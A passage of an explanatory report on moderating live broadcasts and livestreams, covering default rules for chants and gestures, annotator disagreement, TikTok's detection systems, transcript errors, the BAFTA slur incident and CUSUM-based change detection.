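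The remaining option is a content-neutral rule, which applies to a form of words whoever says them and whatever cause they serve. For example, an operator could cut any chant that calls for the death of a person, a group or an institution. The BBC's team could have applied this rule within seconds without taking a view on the Middle East, and a band could read it in advance. But unless the operator wrote exceptions, the rule would also catch "death to fascism" and similar lines in a heavy metal song or a historical play. At Glastonbury it would have missed the tirade about the record company boss, which mattered more to the complaints unit than the chant did.

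The neutral rule looks best for a live decision made in a few seconds, mainly because it is the only one of the five that an operator can apply to words alone. The other four need evidence that usually arrives later, so they are better suited to decisions about the on-demand copy or a performer's next booking. The neutral rule needs a second rule to cover abuse of real people, because it would have let that part of the set through.

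### How viewers split over a gesture

The Glastonbury poll measured whether people accepted the broadcast. A better example of a poll about meaning concerns the gesture that Elon Musk made on 20 January 2025, during a speech celebrating Donald Trump's inauguration. YouGov showed 1,019 American adults a 15-second video of it and asked what it was (*Elon Musk's Gesture*, 2025). These are the shares who gave each of the two main answers and the share who were unsure.

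| Viewers | A gesture from his heart | A Nazi salute | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 37% | 9% |
| Democrats | 18% | 65% | 8% |
| Independents | 33% | 39% | 9% |
| Republicans | 76% | 8% | 8% |

No interpretation of the video had majority support, and the five-point gap between the top two is too small to rank them with confidence, given a margin of error of 4.4 points on each figure. Hardly anyone was unsure, so clearer or longer footage would probably not have brought the two sides together. Party affiliation predicted people's answers far better than any feature of the footage could, since everyone saw the same video.

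Among those who saw the gesture as a Nazi salute, 49% thought Musk made it to show support for Nazi views, while 30% thought he was joking or trying to provoke. So even viewers who agreed on what the gesture was would have disagreed about how to apply a rule based on intent.

Asking the targeted group would not have settled what the gesture meant either. Fortune (2025) reported that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism, called it "an awkward gesture" and "not a Nazi salute". Some Democrats attacked that judgement, and Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez accused the organisation of defending a "Heil Hitler salute".

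### What a single label hides

Moderation software usually learns from examples labelled by annotators, people who mark whether a comment or clip breaks a rule. Several annotators judge each example, and developers commonly keep only the majority's answer. A clip on which five annotators split three to two therefore gets the same training label as one on which all five agreed, and the model learns from the disputed clip as if everyone had agreed on it.

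In an invented case, 100 viewers judge a joke, and ten of them belong to the group it mocks. Nine of those ten want it cut, and so do 18 of the other 90. With 27 of 100 votes for cutting the joke, the majority label is "allowed", and the training data doesn't show that nearly everyone in the targeted group objected.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, 2022) describes a network that keeps annotators' individual judgements. One shared part processes the text, and a separate output for each annotator predicts how that person would answer. Across seven yes-or-no tasks covering hate speech and emotions, this approach did as well as training on majority labels, or better. The spread between the outputs also tracked disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did. Such a model could therefore show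 an operator whether people are likely to disagree about a text, as well as whether it is probably a violation.

Deepak Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). Groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people, were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Adjusting a widely used toxicity tool to the individual user improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Many of the tool's apparent errors were disagreements between people about what is toxic.

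*Jury Learning*, by Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2022), addresses whose judgement should count. The operator specifies a jury, for example one with more women and Black members because they are frequent targets of harassment. The system then picks annotators who fit that description, predicts how each would judge a comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. In the study, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the outcomes.

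Changing the makeup of the jury can change the leading verdict even when the video and the model stay the same. Based on YouGov's figures, a jury of four Democrats, four independents and four Republicans would cast an average of about 5.1 votes for a gesture from the heart and 4.5 for a Nazi salute. With six Democrats, four independents and two Republicans, the averages would be about 3.9 and 5.6.

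The strongest criticism of the method is that it does not tell an operator which jury is fair, so a platform could choose one to get the answer it wanted. Predicting a person's view from their group can also become stereotyping, and some disagreement is only carelessness, which a model should not preserve. But majority voting also involves a choice of jury, made by whoever hired the annotators, and critics can at least challenge a choice that is explicit.

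Newer work has concentrated on how to grade such models. In 2025 the third edition of a shared competition called Learning With Disagreements covered four datasets, including irony and sarcasm, which some readers catch and others miss. Its organisers, Elisa Leonardelli and colleagues, explain in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that they tested whether a model could predict the overall spread of answers and whether it could predict what particular annotators had said. For live moderation, an operator who only wants to know whether a joke will divide the audience needs the first ability, and one who wants to know how the targeted group will read it needs something closer to the second.

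These studies used written text, without time pressure. A live speaker's meaning also depends on tone, gesture and what came just before, and none of the results shows how well the methods would handle those. A cautious operator could still use the methods before the event, by running the slogans and jokes it expects through such a model and writing specific rules for the ones people disagree about most.

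### Rules to write before air

The BBC's *Guidance* on live output says that hard and fast rules for individual incidents "are not practical". That is true of a complete rulebook, since nobody can list every incident, but it is a weaker argument against a short list of defaults that staff can follow when there is no time to think and an editor can override when there is time.

The table below gives example rules for a broadcaster with a short delay. Each rule relies on something a person can see or hear, or something the team can find out before the programme. Where the action is "cut", the operator can often cut only the sound.

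| What happens | Default | When the default changes |
|---|---|---|
| A chant calls for the death of a person, group or institution | Flag the first time, cut if it is repeated | Keep if it is part of a play or song the team has cleared |
| A slogan has several common readings and threatens nobody | Keep | Flag if the speaker has already abused a person or group |
| A speaker abuses a real person by reference to religion, race or a close stand-in | Flag at once, cut if it continues | Keep a short excerpt in a news report |
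| A speaker reads out or quotes a slur | Flag | Cut if the speaker aims it at someone or goes on repeating it |
| A slur is involuntary, and the team knows of the condition | Cut the sound of the word, keep the speaker on air | Keep the word if the programme is about the condition and the speaker agrees |
| A gesture resembles a banned salute | Keep, and escalate to an editor | Cut if the speaker adds matching words or repeats it after a challenge |
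| A performer plays an offensive character | Keep, with a label that names the programme as satire | Treat as real abuse if the performer turns on a member of the audience |
| A news report shows offensive material | Keep, with a warning beforehand | Cut if the footage runs on without comment |

At Glastonbury, staff using these rules would have flagged the tirade about the record company boss and cut the sound if it went on. They would have cut the chant at its first repetition, whatever they thought of the band's politics. Another editor might reasonably choose only to flag the chant, however long it went on, because its target was an army, and could do so by changing one cell of the table. Bands could then see the change before agreeing to appear.

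## Detecting the moment

A rule that cuts a chant at its first repetition can only be applied once the chant has been detected. On a platform with thousands of streams, software has to do this. TikTok's engineers have published fairly detailed accounts of how their software works, but outsiders can't rerun the tests because the clips are private.

### Two paths through one system

*Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that TikTok runs on its live traffic. The system splits every stream into 20-second clips and extracts a few key frames, the sound, and a speech-recognition transcript from each. It then processes each clip in two ways at once.

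The first path is a classifier, a model that sorts clips into known kinds of violation. It uses a clip's frames and sound to produce a score for each kind, in about 0.4 seconds on average. People labelled two million clips to train it. The system also selects new clips for people to label, choosing those that would improve the classifier most, usually the borderline ones.

A classifier recognises only the categories its trainers chose. The second path, which takes about four seconds, instead compares each clip with past violations. One model turns each clip's images into a list of numbers, with similar clips getting similar lists, and the system searches an index of past violations for the nearest lists. In tests, the five nearest results included at least one true match 90.5% of the time, and the nearest hundred did so 99% of the time.

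Pictures alone produce many false matches, because thousands of hosts sit in front of similar backgrounds or play the same game. A second model therefore compares the frames and transcript of the new clip with those of each candidate. Finally, the system checks whether the matches come in the right order. A single match could be chance, but if one clip matches minute 40 of a film and the next matches the passage 20 seconds later, the host is very probably showing the film.

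The matching path adds about 22% to what the classifier finds.

### A large model that trains a small one

The most accurate model TikTok tried needed too much computing power to run on every stream. It was a version of LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model that interprets images and text. TikTok's engineers extended it to process sound and trained it on their own labelled clips.

The engineers used the large model to train a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. The large model scored clips that nobody had labelled, and the small model learned to reproduce those scores, along with some of the large model's internal numbers for each clip. A score of 0.6 carries more information than a plain yes or no, and a platform has a constant supply of unlabelled clips.

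The engineers compared several versions of the classifier. The table gives the share of violations each one caught at two levels of precision.

| Version | Recall at 80% precision | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, pictures only | 44.5% | 13.6% |
| Small model, pictures and sound | 57.2% | 39.7% |
| Small model after distillation | 66.7% | 47.4% |
| Large model, pictures and sound | 70.7% | 55.0% |

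At 80% precision, distillation closed 9.5 points of the 13.5-point recall gap between the small and large models. Adding sound helped the small model about as much. For the large model, sound made almost no difference at 80% precision, but at 90% it raised recall from 35.7% to 55%. That suggests sound is most useful to an operator who wants few wrong cuts.

The model that checks matches on the second path did about as well as the distilled classifier, with 66.1% recall at 80% precision. The paper's abstract gives 76% for this path, but its detailed results include no figure that high at 80% precision.

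In a batch of clips containing 100 violations, the classifier would catch about 67 at 80% precision and raise about 17 false alarms. TikTok tunes its automatic actions to 90% precision, at which the classifier would catch 47 and raise about five false alarms. Software acting alone would miss more than half of these violations, at least the first time it checks a clip.

TikTok handles short videos differently. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight filter that compares each upload with a bank of high-risk examples and sends 2.5% of the traffic to a large model for a decision. In tests on the platform, this increased the volume of automatic action by 41% and used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on everything. However, the large model cannot catch violations that the filter screens out. A short video is also complete when it arrives,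 so the platform has to check it only once, whereas a two-hour stream produces 360 clips, any of which may break the rules.

### What happened on live traffic

Yew and colleagues also tested the system on real viewers, giving each version 10% of traffic for a few weeks. The older classifier used only pictures. The new one, which added sound, transcripts and distillation, reduced views of violating streams by 1.2% and time spent watching them by 2.7%. The confidence interval printed beside the 1.2% figure is about 0.09% to 0.15%, so the two are probably on different scales or one is a misprint. An improved matching path reduced views of unwanted streams by a further 0.6% and views of duplicate streams by 2.3%.

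In a longer experiment, the classifier alone reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%. Adding the matching path reduced them by another 2% to 4%, so about 92% to 94% of those views still happened.

That reduction of 6% to 8% isn't directly comparable with the 67% recall, because recall is measured on labelled clips in a test set, while the live experiment counted people on a platform that already had user reports and other checks. Anyone who opens a stream in its first 20 seconds has also viewed it before the first clip is complete. In the first test, watching time fell by more than views did, which is consistent with the system tending to stop streams after some viewers have arrived. With tens of millions of sessions suspended each quarter, the reduction still spares many people.

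### Mostly other people's broadcasts

The known violations that TikTok's classifier detects are largely unauthorised rebroadcasts. Yew and colleagues give examples such as major sports events, television shows, films and music videos on streams that don't belong to the official broadcaster. The matching path keeps separate indexes for copyright infringement, duplicate content and other matters. The figures therefore measure how well software recognises a football match or a film on the wrong channel, not how well it judges disputed speech.

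A reviewer can look up whether a stream is showing somebody else's football match, but not whether "From the river to the sea" threatens anyone. A recall figure for cases like the chant would therefore depend on whose labels the engineers counted as correct. Matching would not help much either, because it would pick out a news report replaying the chant as readily as the chant itself.

The published comparisons don't show that a general-purpose model would do better either. Yew and colleagues gave the same tasks to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training and measured average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 100% for a perfect system. Gemini scored 8.3% on classification and 30.3% on matching, while TikTok's own models scored about 75% on both. The TikTok team attributes Gemini's low scores to invented details and a lack of training for the task. Another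 likely reason is that the footage doesn't show who owns the rights to it. Google has since released much stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best models available at the end of 2026 would do.

Stronger models can still disagree about what a rule means. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models that read both images and text, giving them all the same moderation policy. They disagreed largely because they interpreted the policy differently, and only a small part of the disagreement was random. Running one model twice on a disputed clip will therefore probably give the same result. A second model may interpret the rule differently, which is a useful sign that the rule needs rewriting.

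### How transcripts mislead

Many moderation systems transcribe audio and check the text. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another TikTok paper, explains why this can both miss harmful content and flag harmless content.

A transcript misses violations that aren't in the words. The sex noises heard during the *Strictly Come Dancing* special in November 2026, a gunshot, or a tone that turns an ordinary sentence into a threat would leave little or no trace in a transcript. A transcript can also make harmless speech look like a violation, because it keeps the risky words but drops context such as tone and laughter. If a gamer laughs and tells a friend "I'm going to kill you," the transcript reads like a death threat.

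Speech recognition also adds errors. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed recordings to eleven current systems at the speed of live speech. On messages that one person read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom's system got 7.4% of words wrong and one of OpenAI's got 7.3% wrong. When the reader whispered, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to only 8.8%. Zoom's system and two from AssemblyAI left out more than a quarter of the whispered words, while seven others left out at most 3%. The team found a similar split between systems in whispered recordings of 107 other speakers. The study tested dictation, which is a different problem from transcribing a noisy concert, but it shows that a good score on clear speech doesn't guarantee a good score in other conditions.

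Words can also be lost before the audio reaches the speech recogniser. To save money, many applications first run a small detector that discards audio it classifies as silence. When Mansoor and colleagues ran one before Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The lost words leave a gap in the transcript that an engineer might mistake for a pause.

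Whisper also sometimes writes sentences for audio that contains no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) measures this on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds. If an invented sentence contains a forbidden phrase, a system that checks only the transcript could cut the stream even though nobody said it.

### Letting the model hear the sound

Ye and colleagues built a model that processes audio directly and compared it with a version given only a transcript. Both also received the same background information about each clip. The tests used 45,500 clips for sexual content and about 117,400 for violence, drawn from three months of traffic in more than 100 languages.

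The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, and 1 is perfect. Random guessing would score roughly the share of violations in the data, which was 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which show how much a score could plausibly change with another sample of clips.

| What the model received | Sexual content | Violence |
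|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402–0.495) | 0.559 (0.520–0.599) |
| Sound, with the pretrained main model left unchanged | 0.488 (0.442–0.534) | 0.562 (0.525–0.602) |
| Sound, with the whole model retrained | 0.554 (0.509–0.599) | 0.580 (0.542–0.619) |

For sexual content, the gain from transcript to fully retrained model is large, and the two ranges don't overlap. This makes sense, since much of the evidence is in sounds other than words. For violence, the ranges overlap almost entirely, so the improvement might be luck. Even for sexual content, replacing the transcript with sound accounts for only 0.041 of the 0.107 improvement, and the rest came with retraining. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not separate the benefit of hearing tone from that of avoiding transcription errors.

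The team trained two versions of the model on the same budget, giving one more practice at transcription and the other more practice at answering questions about sounds. The first made fewer errors on a multilingual transcription test, 20.3% against 29.9%, but was worse at moderation, scoring 0.459 against 0.565 on sexual content and 0.517 against 0.580 on violence. Transcription scores also count a missed slur the same as a missed "the", so an operator who picks the speech model with the lowest error rate could end up with one that is less useful for moderation.

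Accuracy also varies by language. In the transcription test, a TikTok model from the same project got 6.5% of English and 45.5% of Arabic wrong. Its Arabic error was about twice that of a Google model of similar size. Under the same written rules, streamers who speak Arabic may well see more missed violations and more wrong cuts than those who speak English.

Some speech is abusive only because of how it is delivered. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,561 English clips and labelled the toxic ones by whether the words, the delivery or both were the cause. Of the 16,232 toxic clips, 6,728 had harmless words. The team's own model, trained to tell the two sources apart, was 13% more accurate in relative terms than the strongest rival. But the proportions don't show how common such abuse is on ordinary streams, because the team created more than a third of the clips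 artificially, by having a language model write innocuous sentences and a speech generator read them in a menacing or suggestive voice. The categories are also broad and include sarcasm, which few operators would cut a stream for.

Sarcasm is also the case in which tone of voice helps software least. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tests two models that accept sound, in English and Chinese. Adding the recording to the transcript improved their detection of sarcasm by between 1.0 and 6.8 points on average. Given only the melody and rhythm of the speech, neither model could reliably tell sarcasm from sincerity, and one hardly ever labelled anything sarcastic. People don't find this easy without the words either. Even so, operators should expect audio to make software only slightly better at recognising satire than it is with text alone.

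These tests are also less informative about disputed content than their size suggests. In the TikTok tests, at least three people labelled each clip, and up to six labelled ambiguous ones. A clip counted as a confident violation only if the violation label led the next most common label by at least two votes. A clip that split five people three to two would not qualify, so the scores probably reflect performance on clear violations better than on clips viewers disagree about.

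### A slur that nobody in the truck heard

On 22 February 2026 the BBC showed the BAFTA film awards two hours after they took place. One guest was John Davidson, a campaigner whose Tourette's syndrome causes him to shout words involuntarily and whose life had inspired one of the winning films. The BBC knew the risk, and according to Screen Daily (2026) the plans included briefing the audience, preparing lines for the host to read, and bleeping or editing out the strongest language.

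Davidson shouted the N-word while the actors Michael B Jordan and Delroy Lindo, who are both Black, were presenting an award. Nobody in the production truck heard it on the live feed. He shouted it again within ten minutes, during the actress Wunmi Mosaku's acceptance speech, and this time the team heard it and removed it immediately.

RTÉ's *BBC 'profoundly regrets' racial slur controversy at BAFTAs, says Director-General Tim Davie* (2026) quotes Davie's account to MPs. Soon after the second incident, the team began to get reports, including from BAFTA, that somebody had shouted a slur. They thought these referred to the second slur, which they had just removed. They were also busy fitting about three hours of ceremony into a two-hour slot, an edit that removed one winner's words "free Palestine", according to RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026). The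 programme went out with the first slur in it because the team had missed it.

Viewers pointed out the word on social media, but the team did not believe it was audible, and the unedited recording stayed on iPlayer overnight. The BBC decided at about 9.30 the next morning to remove it, according to STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026), and it came down at 11.47, according to Davie's letter.

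The BBC's complaints unit ruled in April that the broadcast had breached editorial standards unintentionally. STV News reports that the unit believed the team because the first slur was "extremely indistinct" and the team had promptly removed the second, so they would have had little reason to leave the first in on purpose. But the unit called the delay in removing the recording a serious mistake. Some viewers might hear the word, and people who came to iPlayer knowing about it were more likely to make it out.

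That last observation also applies to the truck. People hear an indistinct word more easily when they know what to listen for, and once the reports arrived, the team had a word to listen for and time to replay the footage. Asking each caller who had been on stage would have taken a minute and shown that there were two incidents.

Software could have helped here in a way that it can't with a seven-second delay, because the team had two hours and was worried about a handful of words. A search for those words could have used a very low threshold, since a person would have had time to check every alarm. Sixty false alarms over the evening, at half a minute each, would take 30 minutes to check. The search might still have missed a word this indistinct, especially one from the audience, which a silence detector could discard before it reached the recogniser. Separate recordings from the microphones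 in the hall would have made a miss less likely.

Complaints from the public arrived too late to serve as a warning. Ofcom received two about the broadcast that night, 80 the next day, and 129 in total by 2 March. Many of the later complainants may have learned of the slur from the news. Ofcom closed all the complaints because people have to go through the BBC's own process first.

BAFTA, which organised the ceremony, accepted an outside review's conclusion that it had not properly prepared for how such an incident would affect the people present. More careful editing would have kept the word from the television audience, but the people in the hall would still have heard it.

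### Christchurch and events without examples

The BAFTA team knew what kind of thing might happen, but Facebook's software had far less information to work from on 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed 17 minutes of the attack live. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, said some days later that the stream had not triggered the company's automatic detection. Classifiers of the time learned from many thousands of examples, and footage like this was rare. They also had to distinguish it from similar-looking but harmless footage, such as video games. The first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended.

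Newer models need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues trained a large model on general images and language before teaching it TikTok's rules. They found that it needed only 2% of the human-labelled clips that the older kind of classifier used, and that it was considerably more accurate. A current model can also compare footage with a written description of an attack. Gemini's poor scores on rebroadcasts are only weak evidence against this ability, because recognising that a man is shooting at people doesn't depend on who owns the pictures. Avoiding false alarms on shooting games is harder, and these games make up a large share of the content on any streaming platform.

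Matching has changed less. Facebook already compared uploads with known footage in 2019, and in the first day it removed 1.5 million copies of the attack video, 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 were posted before Facebook removed them, partly because people had edited the video or filmed a screen playing it. Newer matching compares what is shown and said in clips, which should make it harder to evade, but it cannot catch the first live showing of an event because there is no earlier copy to match.

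Ye and colleagues describe how filtering training data can leave software unprepared for rare events. Before training a model, engineers remove clips that are noisy, badly aligned or hard to transcribe, and these include a disproportionate share of the rare and chaotic ones. They can compensate by showing the model the surviving examples more often. If the filter has removed every example of some type, they have to change what they collect or how they filter it.

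## Waiting for more evidence

Software can also get a clip wrong because the deciding evidence hasn't arrived yet. *StreamSense* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a video review of a film. The reviewer calls the action really well directed and compares it to *District 9*, an earlier science-fiction film. Then the reviewer adds that it's as if someone had watched the end of *District 9* a bunch of times, which shows that the praise is sarcastic. Software that had to answer in the middle of that sentence labelled the review positive, which was a fair reading of the words so far.

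A streamer who shouts "they all deserve to die" may mean a real group of people or the zombies in a game. Nobody can know the right label until the next few words arrive. The operator can guess, or it can defer the decision until more of the stream arrives. Unless the stream is deliberately delayed, the audience keeps watching while the operator waits.

### Labels written with hindsight

Physical actions such as punches are easier to judge live because they are usually clear as soon as they happen. Sarcasm and hate often become clear only later, but most labelled video datasets don't show when. Annotators watch a whole segment before labelling it, and developers then copy the label to every second of the segment. The opening seconds of a hateful rant are therefore labelled "hateful" even if the speaker has only said hello. A model trained on these labels learns to make confident predictions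 before there is evidence for them.

The copied labels can also contradict each other. When a hateful segment follows a harmless one, the seconds just before and after the boundary may be almost identical but have opposite labels.

Wang and colleagues argue that live training data needs an extra "unknown" label for the seconds before the evidence arrives. The datasets they used have no such label, so they gave less weight to the least informative moments. Their small model processes the last 32 seconds of a stream at a time. In training, each example's weight is the number of seconds this window shares with the labelled segment, divided by the number of seconds the two cover together. For a ten-second segment, an example that ends two seconds in shares 2 seconds out of 40 and gets a weight of 0.05. One that ends with the segment shares 10 out of 32 and gets 0.31. This weighting raised the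 model's scores by an average of 1.3 points out of 100. An operator collecting its own data could go further by pausing each clip at several points and asking annotators whether they would already be willing to decide.

### The wait for the clip to end

A system that judges whole clips can't start until the clip is complete. TikTok's clips are 20 seconds long, so after an event at a random moment, the system waits ten seconds on average, and 20 at worst, before it can start processing. The table uses the processing times that Yew and colleagues measured for TikTok's two paths. Its last column adds the 20-second wait for an event at the start of a clip to a processing time that only one clip in 100 exceeds.

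| Path | Average processing | Event to result, average | Event to result, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.4 s | 10.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Matching with past violations | 4.0 s | 14.0 s | 26.3 s |

A faster model would barely help, since doubling the classifier's speed would save 0.2 seconds out of 10.4. If the server has only two seconds to spare, as in the first section's example, the classifier finishes in time only for the 8% of events that fall in the last 1.6 seconds of a clip.

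Five-second clips would reduce the average wait to 2.5 seconds, but the model would have four times as many clips to process and less context for each. Overlapping clips avoid the loss of context. If the system scores the latest 20 seconds once every second, the average wait falls to half a second and the computation rises twentyfold.

Giving the model less time can also make it less accurate. Li, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *MoS*, sent one-second pieces of video over mobile and Wi-Fi connections to a model that answered questions about them. When they cut the time allowed from 1.2 seconds to 0.6, accuracy fell by between 10.3% and 30.2%, because the device had to send poorer pictures to meet the deadline. They used only 50 questions, none about moderation, so the drop may be larger or smaller in moderation systems.

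Waiting for several clips can make some violations easier to detect. TikTok's engineers tried averaging scores over a longer part of the stream. At 85% precision, recall rose from 62.9% for single clips to 67.7% with one minute of averaging and 70.6% with five. At 90% precision, the level TikTok uses for automatic action, five minutes of averaging slightly reduced recall, from 47.4% to 46.1%, perhaps because it dilutes the few very strong scores. The paper attributes these results to the matching path, but the single-clip figures are the classifier's, so it isn't clear which of the two improved.

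The engineers also varied how long a sequence of matches the system checked before acting. With the longest sequence, wrong alarms fell from 0.04% to 0.01%, while correct detections fell only from 0.35% to 0.34%. Waiting longer suits a stolen film that will run for another hour, but not a slur, which viewers will already have heard.

### Answer, escalate or defer

StreamSense checks the stream once a second, using overlapping windows, so it needs a model that uses little compute for most of the checks. This small model takes in pictures, speech and sound and produces a label with a confidence between 50% and 100%. The system can then accept that label, defer the decision, or escalate the moment to a large model, which receives the current frame and the recent transcript but not the sound.

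Two confidence thresholds that change over time determine whether the system accepts the small model's label, calls the large model or defers. The small model's threshold is 53% one second after the large model last gave an answer, 76% after ten seconds and 100% after 19, which forces a call to the large model. A change in the small model's label also triggers a call. The large model's threshold starts at 93% one second after the last accepted answer and falls by about seven points with each further second. If the large model's confidence is below the threshold, the system defers. By the seventh second the threshold is 50%, which the likelier of two labels always meets, so the system can defer at most six times in a row.

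Wang and colleagues tested this on three collections of recorded video. MOSI has 2,199 segments from 93 YouTube monologues, and their version of MOSEI has 12,803 segments from 2,189 videos. Segments in both are labelled by whether the speaker's opinion is positive or negative. HateClipSeg, the closest of the three to moderation, has 11,714 segments from 435 videos on YouTube and BitChute, a video site with looser rules. Its labels cover hateful, insulting, sexual, violent and self-harm content, which the researchers merged into one "offensive" class.

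The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and macro-F1 gives each class equal weight.

| System | Average latency | Seconds sent to the large model | MOSI | MOSEI | HateClipSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.1 s | 0% | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Large model alone | 0.8 s | 100% | 79.1 | 73.4 | 68.5 |
| Both, no deferring | 0.3 s | 20% | 76.9 | 72.9 | 68.7 |
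| Both, with deferring | 0.3 s | 27% | 79.3 | 74.2 | 72.1 |

With deferring, the combination beat the large model alone on all three collections while using it for only 27% of the seconds. Deferring helped most with offensive content, where it added 3.4 points. The large model gave an answer in 10% of the seconds and the system deferred in the other 17%, so most calls to the large model ended with a decision to wait.

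The large model seems to be needed to decide when to wait. When the researchers used the small model's confidence to decide this, the system deferred 43% of the time and did worse on two of the three collections than it did with the large model and no deferring. A small network trained to choose when to escalate and defer did worse than the hand-written thresholds.

These results are better evidence for the design than for using this system to cut streams. Even the full version labelled only 72.1% of the seconds correctly on HateClipSeg. The researchers held back 20% of the videos for testing, about 87 from that collection. Their description of the scoring doesn't explain how they counted the deferred seconds. If they left those seconds out, part of the improvement comes from skipping the hardest moments.

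The latency figure also understates the delay a viewer would experience at difficult moments. It counts each deferral as one second and averages over all moments, including the easy ones that the small model settles in a tenth of a second. A difficult moment can be deferred for six seconds, and the large model then needs another 0.8 seconds to answer. A deliberate seven-second delay would just cover that, leaving no time for human review. Wang and colleagues recommend a short buffer before the decision.

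Timing is difficult for other models too. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on 740 videos, 481 of which led up to an accident. A model had to warn after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident. The time available was eight seconds in a video of a baby starting to climb out of a cot, and 1.5 seconds in one of a car braking ahead of a cyclist.

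In the strictest test, which required the first warning to come at the right time and identify the right danger, no model succeeded on more than 20% of the accident videos. More sensitive models missed fewer warnings, but mostly gave premature ones instead. They also raised false alarms on ordinary driving, which looks much like driving just before a crash. A moderation system could have the same trouble with wrestling or a heated argument, which look much like the start of a fight. Stronger models have appeared since, and the test covered accidents rather than speech.

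### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades, starting with factories. A machine works normally until some unknown moment, and then its output changes. The inspector wants to notice the change quickly without stopping the line too often for false alarms.

The oldest approach compares each measurement with a limit and ignores earlier ones. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this the Shewhart chart. A moderation system that cuts a stream whenever one clip's score passes a threshold works the same way. This wastes information, because several mildly suspicious clips in a row can be stronger evidence than one very suspicious clip.

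E. S. Page's method of 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total. For each new observation x, the system needs to know how likely x would be if the stream were harmless, f₀(x), and how likely it would be if a violation had begun, f₁(x). The natural logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) is the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the observation points to a violation and negative when it points to a harmless stream. The new total is

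Z = max(0, previous Z + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))),

and the system raises an alarm when Z reaches a height h. Here are six invented seconds with h set at 3.

| Second | Times likelier under a violation | Evidence added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.79 | 3.58, alarm |

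No single second would have triggered the alarm. Without the reset at zero, an hour of seconds like the first two would bring the total to about −2,500, and a violation could then run for a very long time before the total climbed back.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives two bounds that make the method useful for planning. If no violation ever occurs, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h observations. Once a violation begins, the average delay is at most about h/D plus a constant that doesn't depend on h, where D is the average evidence each observation adds after the change. Both bounds are in observations, so they equal seconds only if the system makes one observation a second.

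The estimate can be close to the actual delay. In one of their examples, the measurements become more variable at observation 200, and the alarm height is 10. D is about 0.81, so the formula predicts a delay of about 12.4 observations. In their run, the alarm came 12 observations after the change.

*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) traces the proofs that the method has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that this holds as false alarms become very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it also holds when they are more frequent. Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the operator knows f₀ and f₁.

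### One false alarm in a million seconds

Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per million seconds of a stream, or one every 11.6 days. Then h is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. If each second of a violation adds 0.5 units of evidence, the alarm takes about 27.6 seconds. If each second adds 2 units, it takes 6.9 seconds, which is just within a seven-second delay, not counting processing time.

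A false alarm rate that is low for one stream can still produce many false alarms across a platform. With 10,000 streams running at once, one false alarm per million seconds of each stream means one every 100 seconds across the platform, or 864 a day. Reducing that to one a day requires raising h to about 20.6, which makes the delay 41.2 seconds at D = 0.5 and 10.3 seconds at D = 2. At D = 2, this is only 3.4 seconds longer than before, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

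Because of the same logarithm, accepting more false alarms is a poor way to gain speed. Accepting ten times as many would save 4.6 seconds at D = 0.5 and 1.2 seconds at D = 2. Doubling D would halve the delay, so better evidence usually saves more time than a lower alarm height. A clearer microphone feed or a model that can hear tone of voice might provide that evidence.

The basic theory does not account for streams ending. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower limit on the delay for a stream of fixed length. The limit grows with the logarithm of the length plus the logarithm of one over the permitted chance of a false alarm. For a two-hour stream with one observation a second and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the two natural logarithms add up to 13.5, close to the 13.8 in the example. For an eight-hour stream with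 the same settings, the sum is only 1.4 higher.

### Where the formula breaks down

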